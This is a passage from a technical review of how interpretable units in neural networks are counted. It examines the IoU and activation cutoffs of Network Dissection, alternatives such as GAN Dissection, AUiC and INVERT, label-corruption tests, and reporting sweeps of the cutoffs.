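Freiesleben finds these effects unconvincing and puts the average loss for a class at about 8%. Network Dissection matched up to 37 ResNet units to airplanes, and Freiesleben expects that removing all of them would only slightly reduce the network's ability to detect airplanes. But the effect of removing one unit doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing a group, because the remaining units can compensate for the missing one. When Zhou and colleagues successively removed the units most important for a class, accuracy for that class fell by about 28% after five units and by more than 40% after ten. Removing random units made almost no difference.

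These groups don't settle the airplane question either, because Zhou and colleagues chose the units by how much damage removing them causes. A direct test would remove all the units labelled "airplane" and compare the damage with that caused by removing the same number of other units.

Bau and colleagues came closer to such a test in 2020 with an image generator. They ranked the units in one layer by their IoU with trees and removed the top 20. This reduced the area covered by trees in generated church scenes by 53.3%, while buildings and other objects stayed the same. Switching on the 20 units with the highest IoU for doors added doors to buildings, but hardly ever to trees or the sky.

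This result is the best evidence that units with high IoU have the right causal role, because the units were chosen by IoU alone. It supports using IoU to rank units, but not the 0.04 cutoff, because the top 20 units are the same at any cutoff. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also contribute to trees.

Some evidence supports the count as a measure of whole layers. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, to conv5 greatly reduced both the number of detectors and the damage that removing single units did to particular classes. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, also reduced both. The count therefore fell along with the units' causal specialisation in these cases, although a cutoff of 0.03 or 0.05 might have shown the same pattern.

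Researchers could test directly whether 0.04 marks a change in causal role by separately removing units that score just below and just above it. If both removals harmed the network about equally, the cutoff would separate units with similar causal roles.

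## Ways to choose the cutoffs or do without them

Since there is little justification for either the activation cutoff of 0.005 or the overlap cutoff of 0.04, several groups have tried to derive one of them from the data or to score units without it. All of these methods still need an arbitrary choice to count interpretable units, but they differ in which step requires it and how much the count depends on it.

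### Fitting the activation threshold to each concept

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, gave up the fixed activation quantile when they turned from networks that classify images to networks that generate them. (The concept masks come from a segmentation model, because no annotator has outlined anything in a newly generated image.) For each pair of unit and concept, they choose the activation threshold t that maximises

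I(M_t; L_c) / H(M_t, L_c)

Here M_t is the mask of pixels where the unit's enlarged activation exceeds t, and L_c is the concept mask. I is their mutual information, or how much knowing one mask reduces uncertainty about the other. H is their joint entropy, the total uncertainty about both. The ratio is 0 if the masks are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Bau and colleagues then calculate the IoU at the chosen threshold and label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU.

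The invented horse detector shows what this changes. With a fixed quantile its label was "horse" at 0.005 and "brown" at 0.04. The information ratios for the same overlaps are:

| Quantile q | Ratio for horse | IoU for horse | Ratio for brown | IoU for brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.168 | 0.286 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| 0.04 | 0.046 | 0.078 | 0.009 | 0.080 |
| 0.10 | 0.021 | 0.036 | 0.011 | 0.136 |

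If these three settings were the only choices, horse would get the tightest mask and brown the loosest. Horse would score higher, 0.286 to 0.136, and no one would have to pick a quantile for the whole layer.

Fitting the threshold still leaves the IoU cutoff, and makes it harder to interpret. Bau and colleagues count a unit if its IoU exceeds 0.05 and its pixel accuracy exceeds 75%. At a quantile of 0.005, the IoU expected by chance is far below 0.05 for every concept. A fitted mask can be much larger. For a unit unrelated to the concept, the ratio used to fit the threshold is close to zero at every threshold, so noise determines the size of the mask. At a quantile of 0.10, a random mask has an IoU of 0.064 with the concept brown and agrees with brown's mask on 78% of pixels. If pixel accuracy means that agreement, as it usually does, the random mask passes both tests.

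This matters more for the counts than for the best units in the study, such as one that matches dining tables with an IoU of 0.34 and another that matches sofas with 0.29. Using a single pair of cutoffs, Bau and colleagues report that giving the generator's training process information about whole batches of images increased the variety of matched objects, parts and materials by more than 40%, and that a further change, pixelwise normalization, increased the number of matching units by 19%.

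#### Choosing and scoring on the same images

Fitting the threshold on the same images used to calculate the score can also let a unit pass the IoU cutoff by chance. Suppose a unit's activations are pure noise, and the dataset has 1,000 images with 169 positions each and 1,197 concepts that each cover ten positions in total. For a typical concept, the unit's strongest activation on it ranks about 15,000th among all 169,000, but the highest such rank across the 1,197 concepts is about 14th. A threshold just below that activation gives a mask of 14 positions, one of which shows the concept. The IoU is then 1 / (14 + 10 − 1) ≈ 0.043, which is enough to count the noise unit as a detector at the usual cutoff.

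This couldn't happen with the quantile fixed at 0.005. The mask would cover 845 positions, so even if it included all ten of the concept's positions, the IoU would be only 0.012. A fixed quantile therefore gives some protection against chance matches with rare concepts.

Bau and colleagues avoid most of the problem by choosing the threshold on a separate validation set, because a threshold that fits one set of images by luck is unlikely to fit another. Picking the best of many concepts still gives an advantage, and the list they use is long, with 336 object classes and four halves of each.

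#### Thresholds learned without labels

Another way to avoid fitting the threshold to the concept is to learn it from unlabelled images. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* does this for weighted combinations of units. The method groups a layer's activations into clusters and learns a direction and a threshold for each cluster. A version of Network Dissection then assigns the names.

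Training could end with one cluster that contains everything, so the method penalises any cluster that is active at more than a fraction ρ of positions. Someone has to choose ρ, which plays a role similar to the activation quantile. But ρ is only an upper limit, so a direction for a rare concept can be active much less often than one for a common concept.

### Adding up the counts at every IoU cutoff

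Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Semantic Bottlenecks*, tried to remove both cutoffs. They wanted a measure that gives a single number from 0 (no unit matches a concept) to 1 (every unit matches one perfectly), works for any kind of activation function, and doesn't depend on the size of the concepts. In their view, a count at an IoU cutoff of 0.04 fails the first of these criteria because a layer can get the top score when all its units barely pass.

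Their measure, the Area Under inspectability Curve or AUiC, starts from a balanced version of IoU. They calculate the IoU of the two masks and the IoU of everything outside the masks, each summed over the dataset, and take the average:

B = ½ × (IoU of the masks + IoU of their complements)

For each unit and concept they choose the activation threshold with the highest B, and each unit keeps the concept with the highest B. They then count the share of units that reach a cutoff ξ, for every ξ between 0.5 and 1, and take the area under that curve:

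AUiC = 2 / K × ∫ (number of units with B ≥ ξ) dξ, from ξ = 0.5 to 1

K is the number of units, and the factor of 2 makes the maximum 1.

The lower limit of 0.5 is well chosen because a randomly placed mask never has an expected B above 0.5, whatever the sizes of the mask and the concept. Losch and colleagues don't derive the limit from chance, though. The invented unit has a B of about 0.64 for horse at its tightest setting. Its B for brown is below 0.5 at all three quantiles, even where its IoU is higher for brown than for horse, so brown wouldn't contribute anything.

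A unit with a B of 0.64 counts at every cutoff from 0.5 to 0.64 and at none above, so it adds 0.14 to the area under the curve. The AUiC is therefore the average of 2 × (B − 0.5) over all units, with units below 0.5 counted as zero. When masks are small, their complements overlap almost perfectly, so 2 × (B − 0.5) is close to the ordinary IoU. An AUiC of 0.05 then means roughly that the average unit has an IoU of 0.05 with its best concept.

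#### Ordinary layers and bottlenecks

Losch and colleagues used the measure on networks that segment street scenes, to compare ordinary layers with "semantic bottlenecks", narrow layers that they insert into a trained network to make it easier to inspect. In a supervised bottleneck, they train each of 70 units to recognise one material or part, such as glass or a car's wheel. In an unsupervised one, they push the layer towards having only one active unit at each position.

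Ordinary layers had an AUiC below 0.05 on Broden's concepts, and supervised bottlenecks raised it to as much as 0.2. On the 19 classes that the networks were trained to segment, unsupervised bottlenecks raised the AUiC of the late layers from about 0.1 to 0.6. The supervised result is partly circular because the training labels come from some of the same image collections as Broden.

The comparison also depends on dividing by K. The ordinary late layers have 2,048 or 4,096 units, while the supervised bottleneck has 70. An average of 0.2 over 70 units adds up to 14, and a layer of 2,048 units reaches the same total with an average of about 0.007. Losch and colleagues want each unit to be easy to inspect, so an average suits their purpose. A total would be more useful for finding out how many concepts a layer represents.

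#### What the fitted thresholds add

One result makes a good case against a fixed quantile. An unsupervised bottleneck has units whose output is either 0 or 1. If such a unit outputs 1 at more than 0.5% of positions, the activation threshold T is 1, no activation exceeds it, and the mask is empty. Network Dissection at its default settings gave labels to only 4 of 25 such units, while the fitted thresholds gave labels to 20. (Counting activations equal to T, as in the published formula, would avoid this failure but bring back the one for units that rarely fire.)

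The evidence that balanced IoU gives better labels is less clear. Losch and colleagues compare the labels for four units in a supervised bottleneck, where the intended concept is known. Ordinary IoU labels the hair unit "torso", with a score of 0.07, whereas balanced IoU gives 0.57 for "person" and 0.55 for "hair". But a balanced IoU of 0.55 for hair requires an ordinary IoU of about 0.1 or more, which is higher than the 0.07 for torso. The two methods must therefore have used different masks or averaged differently, and some of the improvement must come from that.

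Fitting the threshold also hides how much the score depends on it. Losch and colleagues measure this dependence with a stability score, which compares a unit's average B over all activation thresholds with its B at the best one. The stability score is between 0.03 and 0.10 for ordinary layers and about 0.94 for unsupervised bottlenecks. Bottleneck units have an advantage because an output of 0 or 1 gives the same mask at every threshold in between. But the low scores for ordinary layers mean their units match a concept only within a narrow range of thresholds.

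#### Equal areas, different counts

Because the area is an average, it can be the same for a layer with many weak matches and a layer with a few strong ones. For example, two layers of 100 units both have a mean IoU of 0.06 if every unit in layer A has an IoU of 0.06, while in layer B 20 units have an IoU of 0.30 and the rest have zero.

| IoU cutoff | Detectors in layer A | Detectors in layer B |
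|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.04 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 20 |
| Area under the whole curve | 6 | 6 |

Layers A and B have the same area, because 100 × 0.06 and 20 × 0.30 are both 6. But layer A has five times as many detectors as layer B at the usual cutoff, and layer A has none at 0.08. A reader can't work out these counts from the area alone, or the number of unique detectors, since all twenty units in layer B could match the same concept.

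### Ranking images instead of cutting activations

A score can do without an activation threshold if it uses only the order of the activations. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, introduce a method of this kind called INVERT. It first reduces each activation map to one number per image, usually the mean. It then takes every possible pair of one image that shows the concept and one that doesn't, and calculates how often the first has the higher activation:

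AUC = pairs in which the concept image has the higher activation / all pairs

If three dog pictures have activations of 5, 3 and 1 and two other pictures have 4 and 0, the dog picture has the higher activation in four of the six possible pairs of a dog picture and another picture, so the AUC is 0.67. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and a unit unrelated to the concept has about 0.5. The unit's label is the concept, or the logical formula of concepts, with the highest AUC. INVERT needs only labels for whole images, which take much less work to make than outlines.

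Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on units in the final layers of five networks, where each unit's correct class is known. On three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT found the correct class for 73% to 87% of units, while Network Dissection found it for 19% to 20%. On two segmentation networks, the methods were nearly equal, at 95% to 99%.

The gap for the classifiers reflects the fixed quantile more than IoU. The test used 20,000 images, or about 20 per class. The top 0.5% is 100 images, so even for a perfect unit, at least 80 of the active images show something else. A final-layer unit also has only one value per image instead of an activation map, so Network Dissection compares the whole image with the box around an object. Network Dissection did well on the segmentation networks, where the units do produce maps.

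#### What the significance test can and can't do

The AUC is closely related to the Mann–Whitney test, which estimates how likely such a difference in ranks would be if the concept had no effect. Each label can therefore be given a p-value. Bykov and colleagues see this as a remedy for the low IoU scores in Network Dissection, which don't show whether a match is a coincidence. For one unit of a vision transformer, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels all had p-values below 0.005.

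INVERT labels a unit with the best match among many concepts, but its p-value applies to a concept chosen in advance. Significance at the usual 0.05 level is therefore too weak a test for counting a unit as interpretable. Bykov and colleagues use up to 1,473 concepts from ImageNet. With that many, a unit unrelated to any of them would still be significant for about 74 by chance, so nearly every unit would have a significant label. Dividing the 0.05 by 1,473 would correct for this.

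Even after the correction, a very weak preference can be significant. In the 50,000-image ImageNet validation set, a class with 50 images needs an AUC of 0.58 to reach the 0.05 level, or about 0.67 after the correction. A broad concept that appears in 5,000 images needs only 0.51, or 0.52 after the correction. The test can rule out some coincidences, but someone still has to decide how high an AUC makes a unit interpretable.

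A high AUC can also mislead when the concept is rare. One ResNet18 unit has an AUC of 0.96 for the formula "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which covers 150 of the 50,000 images. On average, about 2,000 images without these vehicles rank above each image that has one.

INVERT lets the user limit such narrow labels by setting the minimum share of images that a label must cover. For the same unit, raising this minimum to 0.5% lowers the AUC to 0.92. Raising it to 1% lowers the AUC to 0.82 and gives a much broader label about public transport and motor vehicles. The user therefore still chooses a number that, like the activation quantile, affects both the label and the score.

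### Testing the scores with damaged labels

One way to compare AUC with IoU is to check whether a wrong label lowers each score. Oikarinen and colleagues did this by altering the labels of concepts that fit a unit well. The missing-labels test deletes half of a concept's labels at random, imitating a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random labels until there are twice as many, imitating one that is too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. The table gives the share of units for which it did, averaged over eight sets of units from image and language networks.

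| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| AUC as in INVERT | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| Precision alone | 98.7% | 0% |
| Recall alone | 45.7% | 99.8% |

(Precision and recall have the same meaning here as in the rest of this text. Oikarinen and colleagues use the two names the other way round.)

INVERT's AUC fails the missing-labels test because it barely falls when half of a concept's labels are removed. If a unit responds to all dogs and half the dogs lose their label, the labelled dogs still rank near the top. The unlabelled dogs count as errors, but they have little effect among tens of thousands of other images. For a perfect detector of a concept that appears in 10% of images, the AUC falls by 0.026, and for one that appears in 0.1% it falls by only 0.0003. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 in both cases.

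The same weakness probably affects Detection Accuracy, a measure for judging labels that Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) propose in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*. It is the share of images containing the concept in which the unit's activation mask overlaps the concept at all. Makinwa et al. keep the activation quantile of 0.005 and replace only IoU, because IoU nearly always increases when a label becomes longer. In a ResNet-18, a three-concept formula had a higher IoU than a single concept for 99.8% of units, but a higher Detection Accuracy for only 43%.

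But Detection Accuracy is a form of recall, so deleting half of a concept's labels at random would leave it unchanged on average. A scene label fills the whole image, so any activation in the image counts as a detection. When Makinwa and colleagues used the measure to choose labels, 86% of units got a single concept, and the scores were less closely related to the network's accuracy than before. They found the measure more useful for deciding when to stop making a formula longer.

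#### How secure is IoU's pass?

Despite a better average, IoU did poorly on the final layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, where it fell in only 57% of cases when labels were missing. One possible reason is that the mask is much smaller than the concept, so the union is almost the same as the concept and IoU behaves like recall. At a quantile of 0.005, if half the labels disappeared, the IoU of a unit that just reaches the cutoff of 0.040 would fall to 0.038 for a concept covering 10% of the pixels and to 0.026 for one covering 0.5%.

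A loose quantile causes the opposite problem. Oikarinen and colleagues show that random extra labels raise the IoU, instead of lowering it, when the ratio of active to inactive pixels among those without the concept is larger than the IoU. At a quantile of 0.005 this ratio is about 0.005, so no unit with an IoU above the 0.04 cutoff is affected. At 0.05 the ratio is about 0.05, so wrong labels would raise the score of a unit that just passes the cutoff. IoU is therefore a sound score only with a suitable quantile.

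The test also somewhat favoured IoU. No one knows the correct concept for units in hidden layers, so Oikarinen and colleagues used the concept with the highest IoU at the 0.005 quantile. IoU fell in almost every case in those two sets of units.

Correlation between the unit's activation and the concept label passes both tests, has no activation cutoff, and did better than IoU on units with a known function. It is probably the best choice for only finding a unit's label. Counting interpretable units still requires a cutoff, and no one has calibrated one for correlation either. Switching from IoU to F1 (also called Dice), another common overlap score, doesn't help, because F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU) and so ranks units and concepts in the same order. An IoU cutoff of 0.04 is equivalent to an F1 cutoff of 0.077.

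### Keeping the cutoffs and publishing the sweep

If every method leaves a number to choose, researchers can keep the two cutoffs and show how the count of interpretable units changes when the cutoffs change. This needs no new theory, and the results remain comparable with earlier counts.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports a sweep of this kind for a different sort of network, Boltz-1, which predicts the structure of proteins. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations of one of Boltz-1's layers as a larger set of values called latents, which play the role of units. For each latent, a language model is given five stretches of protein, four of which activate the latent, and has to pick the one that doesn't. The latent counts as interpretable if the model is right at least half the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

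By that standard, 17 of 141 latents were interpretable. With a weaker standard, accuracy significantly above chance at the 0.05 level, the number was 61. The same data therefore support a figure of 12% or 43%. (About seven of the 141 would pass the weaker standard by luck.)

The main claimed benefit of filtering latents before using the language model is saving money. The filter discards latents that don't reappear when the autoencoder is trained again from different starting points. A stability score from 0 to 1 measures how well each latent reappears, and the filter keeps those scoring at least 0.5. This reduces the number of latents tested for each interpretable one found from 8.3 to 1.9.

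They fixed both cutoffs in advance at 0.5, a round number. They then varied the stability cutoff across its range at accuracy cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the saving held for all three. For stability cutoffs between 0.35 and 0.70, the number of tests per interpretable latent stayed between 1.6 and 2.8. They say the result does not hold at the extremes, because the filter removes few latents below about 0.25 and leaves fewer than six above 0.75, too few for a reliable estimate. In this sweep they did not vary the activation at which a latent counts as firing, which they set at 60% of its maximum, though they repeated one of their other analyses at 30%.

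#### A sweep for Network Dissection

For Network Dissection, a sweep would start with a grid of activation quantiles, for example 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. A program can find all five activation thresholds for each unit, then tally the overlaps for all five in one pass through the images. For 256 units and 1,197 concepts, this gives about 1.5 million overlaps, which take little storage. Saving the size of each activation mask is also useful, since the share of pixels it covers can differ from the quantile.

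Researchers can use these numbers to calculate each unit's best concept and IoU at each quantile. They can then plot the number of detectors against the IoU cutoff, with one curve per quantile, and do the same for the number of unique detectors.

The curves don't show whether units keep the same labels when the quantile changes. To check this, researchers can take the units that pass at 0.005 and calculate what share have the same best concept at each other quantile. Some label changes are trivial, such as from "tree" to "plant". Others happen because two concepts had nearly equal scores, so it helps to record the gap between the best concept's score and the runner-up's.

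The last step is to repeat everything with an untrained copy of the network, preferably several copies with different random weights. Each copy needs its own activation thresholds. The results for an invented layer of 256 units, all at an IoU cutoff of 0.04, might look like this:

| Quantile q | Detectors, trained | Detectors, untrained | Difference | Same label as at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
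| 0.0025 | 90 | 4 | 86 | 80% |
| 0.005 | 102 | 8 | 94 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 118 | 25 | 93 | 72% |
| 0.04 | 190 | 150 | 40 | 31% |

A quantile of 0.04 gives the most detectors (second column), but most of them would be there without training, and fewer than a third of the original labels remain. Quantiles of 0.005 and 0.01 are equally good by the difference, so a claim that holds at only one of them would be weak.

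If an untrained network isn't available, shuffled labels can serve as a baseline and take less computation. In another part of their study, Jedryszek and Crook score how well each latent matches a known biological concept, then subtract the score the concept gets with shuffled labels. This removes the advantage of common concepts, but an untrained network is a stricter comparison because its units also respond to real patterns.

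A sweep still leaves choices open, such as the range of the grid and which count to report in the abstract. Researchers who report the most favourable cell after seeing the whole grid have the same problem as those who fit a threshold on the images used to score it. Fixing the main pair of cutoffs beforehand avoids this. For a comparison between two networks, the most useful result is the range of quantiles and IoU cutoffs over which one network has the higher count.
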